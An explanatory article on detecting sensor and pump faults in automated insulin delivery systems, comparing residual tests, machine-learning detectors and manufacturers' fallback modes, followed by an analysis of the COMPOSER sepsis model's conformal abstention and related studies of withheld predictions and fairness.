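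The pump delivers a small background dose of insulin, called basal insulin, throughout the day and larger doses, called boluses, for meals or high glucose. Users of commercial systems still have to enter their meals to get the best results, according to *Automated insulin delivery* (Sherr, Heinemann and colleagues, 2022), a consensus report for the European and American diabetes associations. The algorithms predict glucose 30 minutes ahead in Tandem's pumps, 60 minutes ahead in the Omnipod 5 and six hours ahead in the twiist, according to a July 2026 comparison by ADCES, an American association of diabetes educators.

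An insulin delivery system can check its forecast of the next glucose reading five minutes later. This yields 288 residuals a day, enough to test whether one person's residuals look like white noise. Dosing software for other drugs may have only one to three drug levels for a patient.

### Faults in the sensor, the pump and the meal entry

*Real-time detection of Glucose Sensor and Insulin Pump Faults*, a 2014 conference paper by Del Favero, Monaro and colleagues, describes the faults that a detector has to find. A sudden movement can cause a spike, which is a single reading with a large error. If a sleeping person rolls onto the sensor, the pressure can make it read too low for several minutes or longer. The controller may then stop delivering insulin even though the person's glucose is normal.

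Pump faults usually leave the person with too little insulin. The catheter under the skin can kink, become blocked or come out while the algorithm keeps counting the insulin as delivered. Because insulin acts slowly, the effect on glucose typically takes more than 40 to 50 minutes to appear. A long interruption can lead to ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. A rarer but also serious error occurs when the pump's confirmation of a dose never reaches the controller, so the person has more insulin in the body than the algorithm has counted.

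Pumps can measure the pressure in the tube, but many failures of the infusion set (the tube and catheter) do not trigger the pressure alarm, according to *Algorithms for a Single Hormone Closed-Loop Artificial Pancreas*. Sherr and colleagues call infusion sets the "Achilles heel" of these systems. Ordinary use can also cause errors, so *Training and Support for Hybrid Closed-Loop Therapy* advises people who detach the pump for more than 15 minutes to suspend delivery. Otherwise, the algorithm will count insulin that never entered the body.

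Users may also forget to enter a meal, misjudge its carbohydrates or eat only half of it. The resulting change in glucose can look much like a pump fault, so researchers often begin with detecting faults at night, when most people don't eat.

### Predicting the next glucose reading

A research group at the University of Padova has developed several detectors based on the Kalman filter, a method for estimating something hidden from a series of noisy measurements. Its model of a patient has two equations:

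x(t + 1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) + Ke(t)

y(t) = Cx(t) + Du(t) + e(t)

Here y is the sensor reading and u contains the insulin and carbohydrates. The state x is a short list of numbers that summarises how earlier insulin, food and glucose will affect later readings. The term e is the part of each reading that could not be predicted from past data, and is assumed to be white noise. In the 2014 study, the researchers estimated A, B, C, D and K separately for each patient from three days of data.

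The filter does not know the true state, so it keeps an estimate, x̂. It predicts the next reading and then uses the residual to correct the estimate:

ŷ(t) = Cx̂(t) + Du(t)

x̂(t + 1) = Ax̂(t) + Bu(t) + K(y(t) − ŷ(t))

If the filter predicts 150 mg/dL and the sensor reads 158, the residual is +8 mg/dL. In a simple filter with a gain (K) of 0.5, this would raise the next prediction by 4 mg/dL.

Subtracting the filter's equation from the patient's shows what happens to the error in the estimate:

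x(t + 1) − x̂(t + 1) = (A − KC)(x(t) − x̂(t))

In a stable filter, repeated multiplication by A − KC shrinks this error towards zero. The residual y − ŷ then equals e, which is white noise.

This result depends on the model, the sensor and the insulin record all being sound. If the catheter comes out, u includes insulin that the patient never received. The predictions are then too low, so the residuals tend to be positive.

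White residuals do not prove that the sensor is accurate, however, because the filter predicts the sensor's reading rather than blood glucose. If a sensor always reads 15% too high, a model fitted to its readings can still predict them very well. Del Favero and colleagues therefore excluded calibration errors and slow drifts from their study, saying that these faults need completely different methods.

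Biagi, Ramkissoon and colleagues (2017), in *Modeling the Error of the Medtronic Paradigm Veo Enlite Glucose Sensor*, compared sensors with frequent blood tests in ten patients. The mean error was 11.7%. Calibration accounted for an average error of 11.3%, and measurement noise for 4.2%. These add up to more than the total because the errors can partly cancel each other. A residual test is likely to miss much of the calibration error, the largest source of error in this older sensor, which only a blood test would reveal.

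### Twelve small residuals with the same sign

The simplest residual test checks the size of each residual. Suppose residuals have a standard deviation of 10 mg/dL when everything works, and the detector signals a fault when a residual is more than two standard deviations (20 mg/dL) from zero. A residual of +8 mg/dL would not trigger it.

Suppose the pump stops delivering insulin, and glucose begins to rise by 4 mg/dL more every five minutes than the model predicts. The simple filter corrects its prediction by half of each residual. Ignoring noise, the residuals are 4, 6, 7 and 7.5, and they settle at 8, because the correction of 4 then matches the unexplained rise. After an hour, glucose will be 48 mg/dL higher than it would have been without the fault, but no residual will have exceeded 8. The corrections make the filter more accurate, but they also keep the residuals from a slow fault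 too small to reach the limit of 20.

The residuals look much less innocent when taken together. Twelve residuals of +8 have a mean of 8. If they are independent, the standard error of the mean is 10/√12, or about 2.9, so the mean is

8 / 2.9 ≈ 2.8

standard errors from zero. A sound system would produce a mean this far from zero, in either direction, about once in 180 such hours.

The autocorrelation test asks whether residuals resemble those that came k steps earlier. If their expected mean is zero, the autocorrelation is

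r(k) = Σe(t)e(t + k) / Σe(t)²

For twelve residuals, the 95% limits of ±1.96/√N are about ±0.57, whereas for three drug levels they were too wide to be useful. The numerator of the lag-1 autocorrelation, r(1), is the sum of 11 products of 64, and the denominator is the sum of 12, so r(1) is 11/12, or about 0.92, well outside the limits.

These limits are approximate, especially for a sample as small as 12. They narrow to ±0.20 with the 96 readings from an eight-hour night, which makes the test more sensitive but requires a longer wait. A detector that checks many values of k also needs stricter limits, just like a detector that tests many inputs.

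Many programs subtract the sample mean before they calculate autocorrelation. In this example, that would leave twelve zeros, for which autocorrelation is undefined. More realistic residuals would vary around 8, and they might look random after the subtraction. A detector should therefore test whether the mean is zero as well as test for correlation.

A still simpler test uses only the signs. If residuals are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, a run of at least twelve equal signs starts at a given reading when the previous sign was different and the next eleven are the same. The probability is

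(1/2) × (1/2)¹¹ = 1/4,096

At 288 readings a day, such a run starts by chance about once in 14 days. Requiring 14 equal signs would reduce this to once in 57 days but add ten minutes of delay. A single spike also has little effect on a test of signs, because an error of 100 mg/dL counts the same as an error of 1 mg/dL.

### Correlated sensor errors

The figure of 14 days is too optimistic if the errors are correlated, as they are in real sensors. When a sensor reads a little high, it will probably still be reading high five minutes later. Biagi and colleagues modelled the noise of each individual sensor as

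s(t) = 1.367s(t − 1) − 0.4816s(t − 2) + w(t)

where w is white noise. The correlation between neighbouring errors is 1.367 / (1 + 0.4816), or about 0.92. With bell-shaped errors, two neighbours would then have the same sign about 87% of the time, compared with 50% for independent errors. If a detector's residuals were as strongly correlated as that, runs of twelve equal signs would occur several times a day, with nothing wrong.

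A Kalman filter can remove some of this correlation. If a patient's sensor errors always follow the same pattern, a model fitted to that sensor's readings can include the pattern in its predictions. The remaining correlation depends on how well the model fits, and a replacement sensor may behave differently. It is therefore safer to set the alarm limit using data from the patient's own fault-free nights than using the formula for white noise.

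A second sensor provides another check. Howsmon, Cameron and colleagues (2017), in *Continuous Glucose Monitoring Enables the Detection of Losses in Infusion Set Actuation*, give the example of a patient who wears two sensors, and treat a difference of more than 20 mg/dL between them as a possible fault. If a sleeping patient compresses only one sensor, the difference shows it immediately. But comparing two sensors cannot reveal an error they share, and in Biagi and colleagues' data, the noise common to a patient's two sensors had a median variance about three times that of the noise specific to each sensor. The patient also has to wear twice as much equipment.

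### The Padova tests

The Padova group first used the size of the residuals to detect faults. In *An Online Failure Detection Method of the Glucose Sensor-Insulin Pump System*, Facchinetti, Del Favero and colleagues (2013) compared overnight sensor readings with the filter's predictions and signalled a fault when they differed too much. They simulated spikes, a loss of sensor sensitivity and a failure of insulin delivery in 100 virtual patients. The method missed very few faults, and its false-positive rate was below 10% on average. The team also applied it to three real people, too few to give a reliable error rate.

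Del Favero and colleagues extended the method to the whole day in 2014, using the patient's meal entries. They simulated 100 patients eating three meals a day and used three alarms, all with limits of three standard deviations:

- One reading outside the limits for a five-minute prediction indicated a sensor fault.
- Three such readings in a row indicated a wrong meal entry or a faulty meal bolus.
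- A fault in basal delivery required every reading from 15 to 60 minutes after a forecast to be outside its limits.

The first alarm also served as a small fail-safe. When a reading was outside the limits, the filter did not use it to correct its estimate. Otherwise, one bad reading would have distorted the next prediction too.

This alarm detected 84% to 87% of spikes of 10 mg/dL or more, and 62% of those of 7.5 mg/dL. Its specificity, the share of sound readings that it did not flag, was about 98%, which means about six false detections a day at 288 readings a day. Normally distributed errors with the assumed spread would have produced less than one a day, so even in a simulation the residuals did not quite match the model's assumptions.

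The second alarm detected at least 89% of meal entries that were wrong by half or more. On fault-free data, it raised a false alarm in 19% of four-hour periods, or about once a day. The third alarm did worst, detecting half of the real faults only when they were large and lasted at least four hours. The researchers attributed this to the difficulty of predicting glucose far enough ahead. Each new five-minute prediction adjusts to the rising glucose, while a one-hour prediction has wide limits because so much can happen in an hour.

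*Application of the Continuous-Discrete Extended Kalman Filter* describes a method that also combines short and long predictions, testing both the filter's immediate residuals and its 90-minute residuals. Again in a simulated patient, the method found 93% of spikes. However, spikes are the easiest fault for such a test to detect, because each one produces a large residual before the filter has had time to adjust.

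*Detection of Glucose Sensor Faults in an Artificial Pancreas via Whiteness Test* (Manzoni, Rampazzo and Del Favero, 2021), from the Padova group, compared two ways of detecting sensor faults from residuals. One tested the size of the residuals, and the other tested their pattern for whiteness, meaning a lack of autocorrelation, using a correlogram, which plots autocorrelation at different delays. Both used an individual model for each patient and predicted only one reading ahead. All the patients were simulated.

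In a 2023 comparison, the group then applied the idea to a pump that stops delivering insulin overnight. They fitted each model to seven days of a simulated patient's data and tested several properties of the residuals, including mean, median, variance and whiteness. The best detector was a sign-sum test, which checks for an excess of positive or negative residuals. It detected 91.3% of the failures with less than one false alarm every ten days. The earlier test of size detected 82.7% with a similar number of false alarms, so the new test roughly halved the share of failures missed.

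This result is expected from the example of twelve small residuals, because a blocked catheter pushes many residuals in the same direction without making any single one very large. When the researchers also added missing readings, compressed sensors and forgotten meals to the simulation, sensitivity stayed about the same and false alarms increased only slightly.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts the simulator, developed by the University of Virginia and Padova, in place of animal tests before trials in people. The simulator also lets researchers know exactly when each fault began. But the 2021 and 2023 results come from virtual patients whose faults and sensor noise the researchers designed. Real catheters may leak for hours before they fail completely, and illness or exercise can change a person's response to insulin overnight. The recall of 91.3% is good evidence that signs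 carry more information than size alone, but it is weak evidence of how many failures the detector would find in people at home.

### Detectors without a model of the patient

A detector can also look for unusual combinations of glucose and insulin without predicting the next reading. Howsmon and colleagues compare a person's average glucose over the last hour with the average over the last 24 hours. The method adds up the difference while the one-hour average is higher. It also estimates the insulin in the blood from the doses given and compares those estimates over the same two periods.

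The alarm sounds only when the accumulated glucose difference passes a limit, estimated insulin is more than 40% above its 24-hour average, and glucose is still rising fast enough. High glucose alone often follows a meal, but high glucose that keeps rising despite extra insulin is more suspicious because the insulin may not be reaching the body. The method needs no meal entries and adjusts to people whose glucose is usually high, but it assumes a typical speed of insulin absorption. Its sensitivity fell to 44% in a group that received a drug to speed up absorption.

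This study's main strength is its use of real patients and real failures. The training data came from 20 people and contained 23 infusion-set failures in about 353 days. The method detected 71.8% of the failures, with 0.28 false alarms a day. Results were similar in two further groups of patients.

Those rates imply about 99 false alarms and 17 correct ones in the training data, so about one alarm in seven was correct. Participants wore each infusion set for nearly six days on average, about twice as long as usually advised. Someone who changes sets more often would probably have fewer failures and a smaller share of correct alarms. Howsmon and colleagues acknowledge the risk of alarm fatigue but note that the median glucose at a false alarm was 292 mg/dL. Many of these people probably needed more insulin even though their infusion set was working.

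Detection was slow, with a median delay of 262 minutes, by which time glucose averaged 289 mg/dL in the training group. Nobody knew exactly when each failure began, so engineers and clinicians used the last low point in glucose as the start. The method still detected failures earlier than the patients did. Some of the failures it missed might have triggered an alarm later if staff had not already replaced the infusion set. Missed failures lasted an average of 4.9 hours, compared with 10.6 hours for detected ones.

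Howsmon and colleagues compared their method on one group of patients with three earlier ones, all of which found the same 73% of failures. One of these used a patient model to compare two possibilities, that insulin was working fully or not at all. Another sounded an alarm when glucose reached 305 mg/dL. The new method had fewer false alarms than any of them, even though the earlier ones had been trained on those same patients. This shows that a more detailed model does not automatically give a better detector, but with only 15 failures, it does not show that patient models are unnecessary.

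Later work has used machine learning to find anomalies, patterns that differ from a person's normal data. Meneghetti, Susto and Del Favero (2019), in *Detection of Insulin Pump Malfunctioning to Improve Safety in Artificial Pancreas*, explored this in simulated patients. The approach is unsupervised, so it needs no examples labelled as faults. Meneghetti and Del Favero (2022), in *Machine Learning-Based Anomaly Detection Algorithms to Alert Patients Using Sensor Augmented Pump*, tested an adapted version on data from 20 real patients. It detected 15 of 20 failures, on average about two hours before the patients' infusion sets were replaced, with 0.08 false alarms a day. With so few failures, the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 53% to 89%.

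In *Supervised and Unsupervised Approaches for the Real-Time Detection of Undesired Insulin Suspension*, Idi, Facchinetti and colleagues (2024) asked whether a detector should learn from one patient or many. They simulated two groups of 100 patients for a month each. A random forest trained on labelled faults from many patients detected 82% of faults, with 0.21 false alarms a day. An isolation forest, which looks for data points that are easy to separate from the rest, detected 80% with 0.06 false alarms a day when it was trained on each patient individually. The researchers suggest using a general detector for a new patient until the system has collected enough personal data.

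The same group's next method used an autoencoder to summarise a patient's data and a random forest to classify it. Idi, Prendin and colleagues (2025) report in *Autoencoder-Based Detection of Insulin Pump Faults in Type 1 Diabetes Treatment* that the method found 93% of faults in simulated patients, with two false alarms in three months.

| Detector | Patients | Failures found | False alarms per day |
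|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of Kalman residuals, overnight (2023) | Simulated | 91% | Under 0.10 |
| Recent against long-term averages, Howsmon and colleagues | Real | 71–73% | 0.27–0.28 |
| Anomaly detection, Meneghetti and Del Favero | Real | 75% | 0.08 |
| Personal isolation forest, Idi and colleagues (2024) | Simulated | 80% | 0.06 |
| Autoencoder and random forest, Idi and colleagues (2025) | Simulated | 93% | 0.02 |

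The two most sensitive methods were tested only in simulation, so the table cannot show whether they are better than the others. A fair comparison would test all five on the same real patients, including their meals, and measure how long each took to signal a fault.

### What marketed pumps do

The checks that manufacturers describe are simpler than a whiteness test. Medtronic's MiniMed 770G pump has a fail-safe mode called Safe Basal, in which it delivers insulin at a constant rate based on the person's past use and ignores the current sensor reading. Medtronic's *Safe Basal*, a help page, lists the conditions that trigger it:

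- The pump has delivered its minimum automatic dose for two and a half hours, or its maximum for four hours.
- The sensor may be reading too low.
- A finger-prick blood test differs from the sensor by 35% or more.
- The pump has received no sensor data for more than five minutes.

The finger-prick check also uses a residual, the difference between the blood glucose meter's reading and the sensor's. It can catch calibration errors that a Kalman filter may miss. Dose limits catch problems indirectly. If the pump has delivered insulin at the maximum allowed rate for four hours and glucose is still high, the sensor may be reading too high or the insulin may not be reaching the body. The person may also need more insulin, for example during an illness.

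A constant basal rate is a sensible compromise if the sensor is wrong, because it protects the person from a large dose based on a false high and from a long suspension based on a false low. It does not help if the catheter is blocked, because the basal insulin cannot get through either. Safety then depends on the warning and on somebody changing the infusion set. ADCES advises users of every pump to check for ketones, a sign of too little insulin, and to replace the set if glucose stays unexpectedly high, for example above 300 mg/dL for more than two hours.

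When the 770G is in Safe Basal, the automatic-mode shield on its screen turns grey with a white outline. In most cases, the user restores automatic dosing by entering a blood glucose reading. The pump can prompt for this with a message such as "BG required", but only if the user has switched on the relevant alert. If the sensor signal drops out, the screen shows dashes, and the "Lost sensor signal" alert comes only after 30 minutes. A person who is asleep or has turned off the optional alerts could be in Safe Basal for some time without knowing.

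If the problem lasts 90 minutes, the 770G switches to manual mode and delivers the basal rates the user or clinician has programmed. Medtronic's *Exiting SmartGuard Auto Mode* lists other reasons for leaving automatic mode, including a high-glucose alert, turning off the sensor and failing to clear a message about suspended insulin within four hours. After an alarm that resets the pump, the user must turn automatic mode back on and wait through a five-hour warm-up.

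Other manufacturers have made different choices. The table follows the ADCES comparison from July 2026.

| System | Trigger | Insulin delivered | Message and way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMed 780G | Dose at its limit, lost sensor data or doubts about sensor accuracy | Safe Basal, at a rate the algorithm has set | The pump shows a "time to exit"; the user enters a blood glucose reading before it expires, or the pump goes to manual mode |
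| Omnipod 5 | No sensor data for 20 minutes, or a long suspension of insulin | A basal rate the algorithm has set | Full automation returns with the sensor data; after a long suspension, the user clears a "check blood glucose" alarm |
| Tandem t:slim X2 and Mobi | No sensor data for 20 minutes | Programmed basal rates | Automation returns with the sensor data |
| twiist | No sensor data for more than 15 minutes | Programmed basal rates, within 30 minutes | Automation returns with the sensor data |
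| iLet | Lost contact with the sensor | Automatic doses based on blood tests and earlier insulin needs | The pump prompts for blood tests; normal operation returns when the sensor reconnects |

The Tandem and twiist pumps have no intermediate mode, so they go straight to the programmed rates. Sherr and colleagues warn that these rates may be wrong for the person's situation at that moment. This could be a particular problem after months of automatic dosing, when nobody has had much reason to update them. A rate the algorithm has learned from recent use may fit better, but it can be wrong if the sensor was inaccurate or the catheter was leaking during that time.

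The Omnipod 5 never switches to manual mode by itself. If it has delivered its maximum dose for a long time, it prompts the user to check the sensor and find out why glucose is high. In the same situation, the 770G reduces delivery to the basal rate. Reducing the dose is safer if the sensor is reading falsely high, because more insulin could cause dangerously low glucose. Continuing automated dosing is better if glucose really is high and the insulin is reaching the body. The pump's own data may not distinguish between these cases, which is why both companies ask for a blood test.

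A long sensor outage is riskiest with the iLet, because it has no programmed basal rates to fall back on and can run on blood glucose tests for at most 72 hours. After that it delivers no insulin until the sensor reconnects, so ADCES calls a backup plan vital for anyone whose sensor may be out of use for longer. The iLet displays the person's usual daily, basal and meal doses, which can help in planning injections. Sherr and colleagues say that users of any automated system should be able to return to ordinary pump treatment or injections when it fails.

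These designs also differ in how much the user must do. A pump that resumes automatically when the signal returns needs no action, whereas one that requires a finger-prick test may wake someone at night. The test is better evidence that the sensor is accurate, because a restored signal shows only that readings are arriving again. A manufacturer could reasonably require the test after an implausible reading but not after a brief loss of connection. Medtronic's separate conditions partly follow this approach.

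### Regulators' definition of a fallback mode

Regulators call such devices physiologic closed-loop systems because they measure something in the body and use the result to adjust treatment. The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) gives manufacturers recommendations on design, testing and labelling. The consultancy RegDesk summarises the guidance's definition of a fallback mode as the state a device enters when it stops operating because it has detected a fault.

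Under that definition, a pump enters the fallback mode only after a fault is detected. A pump that loses its sensor signal can enter the mode within minutes, but one with an undetected blocked catheter stays in normal operation and may keep increasing the dose. Complacency, which the guidance also defines, makes the user less likely to notice that their glucose is rising.

The FDA guidance is not binding, and a manufacturer may use another approach that meets the law. The international standard IEC 60601-1-10 is more formal. It specifies requirements for how companies analyse, design, verify and validate a closed-loop controller (IEC, 2020). The standard covers adaptive controllers and neural networks as well as simpler ones, so a company that claims to follow it must still meet those requirements after replacing a fixed formula with a model that learns.

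## A sepsis model that withholds its prediction for unfamiliar patients

COMPOSER, a sepsis model at the University of California San Diego, can withhold its prediction for one patient at a given hour and keep scoring everyone else, whereas Michigan stopped its sepsis alerts for every patient. It labels the withheld result "indeterminate". *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) presents this design as a way to reduce false alarms caused by wrong entries, missing data and patients unlike those in the training records.

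### From hourly measurements to a score

COMPOSER uses 40 facts about each patient, such as heart rate, white cell count and age, and repeats its calculation every hour:

1. It fills gaps in the data by carrying forward the last measurement. If a patient has never had a particular test, it uses the average result.
2. It gives old measurements less weight.
3. A neural network compresses the data into 40 numbers.
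4. A statistical test compares those numbers with the numbers of earlier patients.
5. If the patient passes, a second network calculates a sepsis score between 0 and 1. If not, the result is "indeterminate".

The weight in the second step is

weight = 2 × (1 − 1 / (1 + e^(−α²δ/24)))

where δ is the measurement's age in hours and α is a number that the model learns for each kind of measurement. With α at 1, a new result counts in full, a day-old one for 54% and a two-day-old one for 24%. The inputs are distances from the average, so an old result fades towards the average. This lets the model allow for stale data without learning how often each hospital orders tests, a habit that may not carry over to other hospitals.

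### The conformal test

The fourth step is a conformal test, which checks whether a new case looks unusual beside a set of reference cases. COMPOSER measures how alike two patients are by the cosine of the angle between their lists of 40 numbers. This is 1 if the lists are in the same proportions, and lower the more they differ. A patient's unusualness is the sum of these similarities with the sign reversed:

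η(i) = −Σ cos(i, j), over all other patients j

The standard p-value is then

p = (reference patients at least as unusual + 1) / (reference patients + 1)

Suppose three of 199 reference patients are at least as unusual as the new one. Then p = (3 + 1) / (199 + 1) = 0.02. That is below the threshold of 0.05, so the software withholds the prediction.

The added ones count the new patient. If this patient comes from the same population as the other 199, they are equally likely to hold any rank from most to least unusual among the 200, so their chance of being among the ten most unusual is 10/200, or 5%. Shashikumar and colleagues' formula leaves out both ones and gives 3/199, or 0.015. The omission rarely changes the decision when the reference set is large, but it can push the rate of wrongly withheld predictions slightly above 5%.

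COMPOSER runs the test twice, once against a set of patients with sepsis and once against a set without, and withholds the score only if p is 0.05 or lower both times. If the patient in the example had a p-value of 0.30 against the patients without sepsis, the model would give a score. A septic patient whose data look like those of patients without sepsis can therefore pass the test and get a low score with no warning.

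### What the 5% limit covers

If new patients and reference patients are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, the test will reject at most 5% of new patients by chance. It doesn't guarantee that the scores of accepted patients are right, or that it will catch every patient who differs from the reference patients.

Even the 5% limit no longer applies once the population has changed. The test may still reject many of the new patients, as its designers intend, but nothing guarantees how many. Because it uses only the inputs, it can also miss concept drift completely.

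COMPOSER's patients were probably not exchangeable with its reference sets. Its developers chose the reference cases by how much data was missing and how well the model's scores matched the outcomes, so they are cleaner than a random sample. In every group tested, the model withheld at least 13.6% of hourly predictions for patients without sepsis. The threshold of 0.05 is best treated as a setting to tune, much like δ in the Vanderbilt drift detector.

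Other conformal methods give a set of possible answers that is guaranteed to contain the right one in, for example, 95% of cases. This guarantee also depends on exchangeability. *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification*, a 2026 study of pancreatic cancer, transferred such methods from one group of patients to another. With a target of 95%, none of the four versions included the right answer in more than about 85% of cases, so their error rates were at least about three times the intended 5%.

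The share of withheld predictions can help detect drift. A 2026 audit of software that detects attacks on computer networks, *The dashboard says “perfect”*, found that the basic model's promised rate of 90% fell to between 15% and 38% on data from another year. The model also abstained in 42% to 85% of cases, up from roughly 10%, so anyone tracking abstentions would have noticed the change without outcome labels. Abstaining more often did not always make the remaining answers safe. When the model was trained on 2017 data and tested on 2018 data, 98% of the accepted answers were right, but only 42% were right when the years were swapped. Shashikumar and colleagues suggest that hospitals track COMPOSER's indeterminate results weekly or monthly and treat a rise as a reason to update the model.

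### False alarms at a second hospital

The 2021 study covered 515,720 patients in intensive care units and emergency departments in San Diego and at Emory University Hospital in Atlanta. The developers trained the model only on San Diego patients, so Emory was the harder test. They compared COMPOSER at Emory with a plain neural network that used the same inputs but never abstained.

| Result at Emory | Intensive care, plain network | Intensive care, COMPOSER | Emergency, plain network | Emergency, COMPOSER |
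|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms per 100 patient-hours | 29.6 | 4.3 | 17.2 | 3.8 |
| Specificity | 67.0% | 90.7% | 82.1% | 94.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 23.0% | 24.3% | 13.0% | 13.4% |
| AUROC | 0.910 | 0.925 | 0.910 | 0.938 |

At these rates, the plain network would raise about six false alarms an hour in a 20-bed intensive care unit, and COMPOSER would raise fewer than one. The positive predictive values don't fit the other results. Only about 3% of the hourly predictions in intensive care concerned sepsis, so a network with a specificity of 67% could not have a positive predictive value above 9%, even if it caught every case. The reported 23% must be an error or come from a different way of counting.

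The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of abstention, because COMPOSER weights and compresses the data differently from the plain network. In intensive care, COMPOSER withheld at most 27.8% of predictions for hours without sepsis. For abstention alone to explain the fall in false alarms, the plain network would have had to raise false alarms in more than nine in ten of those withheld hours. The other changes probably helped too. A cleaner experiment would run COMPOSER on the same patients with and without the conformal test.

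COMPOSER withheld predictions about half as often when patients had sepsis:

| Unit | Withheld, hours without sepsis | Withheld, hours with sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 24.6–27.8% | 12.4–13.9% |
| Emergency department | 13.6–16.1% | 6.5–9.9% |

### Live use in two emergency departments

COMPOSER went live in two San Diego emergency departments on 7 December 2022. If a patient's score passed the threshold, a nurse who opened the chart saw an alert with the main factors behind the score. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared 5,065 patients with sepsis from the 705 days before the launch with 1,152 from the 145 days after it.

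After the launch, 9.5% of these patients died in hospital. A statistical model that allowed for season, patient severity, COVID-19 and other factors projected that 11.4% would have died without COMPOSER. The difference of 1.9 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 3.5) corresponds to 22 fewer deaths than projected. Staff completed the recommended set of sepsis treatments and tests for 53.4% of patients, compared with a projected 48.4%.

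More than half of the mortality benefit depends on the projection. Actual mortality before the launch was 10.3%, so the before-and-after difference is only 0.8 points, less than one standard error. The higher projected mortality may well be right, because the months after the launch were mostly winter, when sepsis outcomes tend to be worse. But both departments started using the model, so there was no comparison group from the same months. Mortality fell significantly at only one of the two departments.

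The number of patients counted as septic also rose, from 7.2 to 7.9 a day. The study's definition of sepsis requires a blood culture and several days of antibiotics, and an alert can prompt both. If the additional 110 or so patients were mild cases who all survived, mortality among the rest was about 10.5%, no better than before. The two groups had similar severity scores and other illnesses, which is evidence against this explanation but doesn't rule it out.

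Even if COMPOSER did save lives, the study can't show whether abstention contributed. The hospital introduced the scores, alerts, staff training and regular feedback to nurses together, and there was no comparison group scored by the same model without the conformal test. Boussina and colleagues report an average of 235 alerts a month, or 1.65 per nurse, but their main results don't include the number of predictions withheld. Abstention may have helped by keeping alerts few enough for nurses to take seriously, as they left only 5.9% unanswered.

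### Patients without a score

Missing data is one reason for an indeterminate result, and a patient who has just arrived may be very sick but have had few tests. The 2021 figures are fairly reassuring. In the median group, 1.1% of patients with sepsis had no score throughout the period when an alert would have been useful. Among 1,152 patients with sepsis, that would be about 13 people. Because COMPOSER tries again every hour, most of the others still got a score after a delay.

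Those 13 might get less attention than they would if the hospital had no model. The San Diego alert appears only when a score is high, so a nurse presumably can't tell an indeterminate result from a low risk. Shashikumar and colleagues concede that it is not obvious how staff should treat the two differently.

Telling clinicians that the model has abstained does not fully solve this problem. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested 259 clinicians from nine US states on written cases of acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, any combination of them or none. Clinicians first treated three patients without AI. For the next six, half the clinicians saw all the model's predictions, and the other half saw the message "the model defers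 to you" in place of the wrong ones.

| Decisions where the model was wrong | No AI | Wrong prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unnecessary treatment, among those who didn't need it | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed treatment, among those who needed it | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the wrong predictions prevented the unnecessary treatment, but clinicians still missed treatment that was needed. For every 100 conditions that needed treatment, they missed about 11 more when the model abstained than when they had no AI, even though they had ticked a box confirming that a deferred condition might still be present. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may take an abstention as a sign that the condition is absent, or may think more about the conditions that have a visible prediction.

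Missed treatment rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 points among those who had, so experience may help. But the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, and the study was too small to test this difference properly. Written cases also lack the pressure of a real ward. On the other hand, the researchers used the known diagnoses to hide every wrong prediction, which no real system could do.

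A hospital could reduce the risk by deciding in advance what happens when the model abstains. Shashikumar and colleagues propose separating indeterminate results by score and by the amount of missing data, so that the system could recommend more laboratory tests for some patients. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* describes San Diego's newer version, which keeps the conformal test. When a score falls in a range where the model is often wrong, the system also uses a language model to compare sepsis with conditions that resemble it, such as a heart attack or a blood clot in the lung. This is more useful to clinicians than no output, but the system does it only for patients with uncertain scores, not for those the conformal test has rejected.

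*Artificial intelligence for antimicrobial resistance*, a 2026 review, lists similar responses for models that predict whether an antibiotic will work. When a prediction is uncertain, staff can wait for the standard laboratory test, start a broad-spectrum antibiotic if delay would be dangerous, or call a specialist. In one study it cites, a conformal method marked 12.5% of cases as uncertain. Those cases included half of the model's errors, and the other half carried no warning. Shryock (2026) reports in *AI's new prescription* that researchers at MIT have designed an add-on for existing clinical models that recommends specific tests or a specialist when a model's confidence exceeds what the evidence justifies.

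### Unequal withholding

Abstention can also withhold predictions from some groups more often than from others. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) points out that models tend to be least certain about groups with few people in the training data. A rule that withholds uncertain predictions will affect those groups most. The overall rate can hide this difference. If a model withholds 10% of predictions for 900 patients and 30% for a minority of 100, the overall rate is 12%.

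Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, examined whether withholding predictions makes decisions less fair. They used emergency records from Vanderbilt and from MIMIC, a public database from a Boston hospital. One model predicted intensive care or death, and another predicted readmission within 30 days. A separate "auditor" model then suppressed predictions likely to be wrong or uncertain.

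Brown and colleagues partly simulated the clinicians by taking the decisions in the records and changing some of them according to a rule. If the model predicted a worse outcome than the clinician had expected, the simulated clinician always accepted the prediction for patients who were old, had many illnesses, took many drugs, or had a severe complaint, and accepted it 20% of the time for others. The table gives the AUROC of the resulting decisions, with a range for the three kinds of auditor.

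| Prediction and data | Model alone | Clinicians alone | All predictions shown | Some suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care or death, Vanderbilt | 0.868 | 0.772 | 0.796 | 0.773–0.784 |
| Intensive care or death, MIMIC | 0.881 | 0.804 | 0.837 | 0.806–0.811 |
| Readmission, Vanderbilt | 0.814 | 0.905 | 0.814 | 0.905–0.914 |
| Readmission, MIMIC | 0.829 | 0.927 | 0.821 | 0.885–0.917 |

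Withholding predictions for unfamiliar patients worked better than showing every prediction only when the clinicians were better than the model. When the model was better, withholding removed too much good advice. When predicting readmission in the MIMIC data, clinicians did best with no model.

To measure unfairness, Brown and colleagues compared how often decisions were right and wrong in two groups:

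unfairness = ½ |difference in true positive rates| + ½ |difference in false positive rates|

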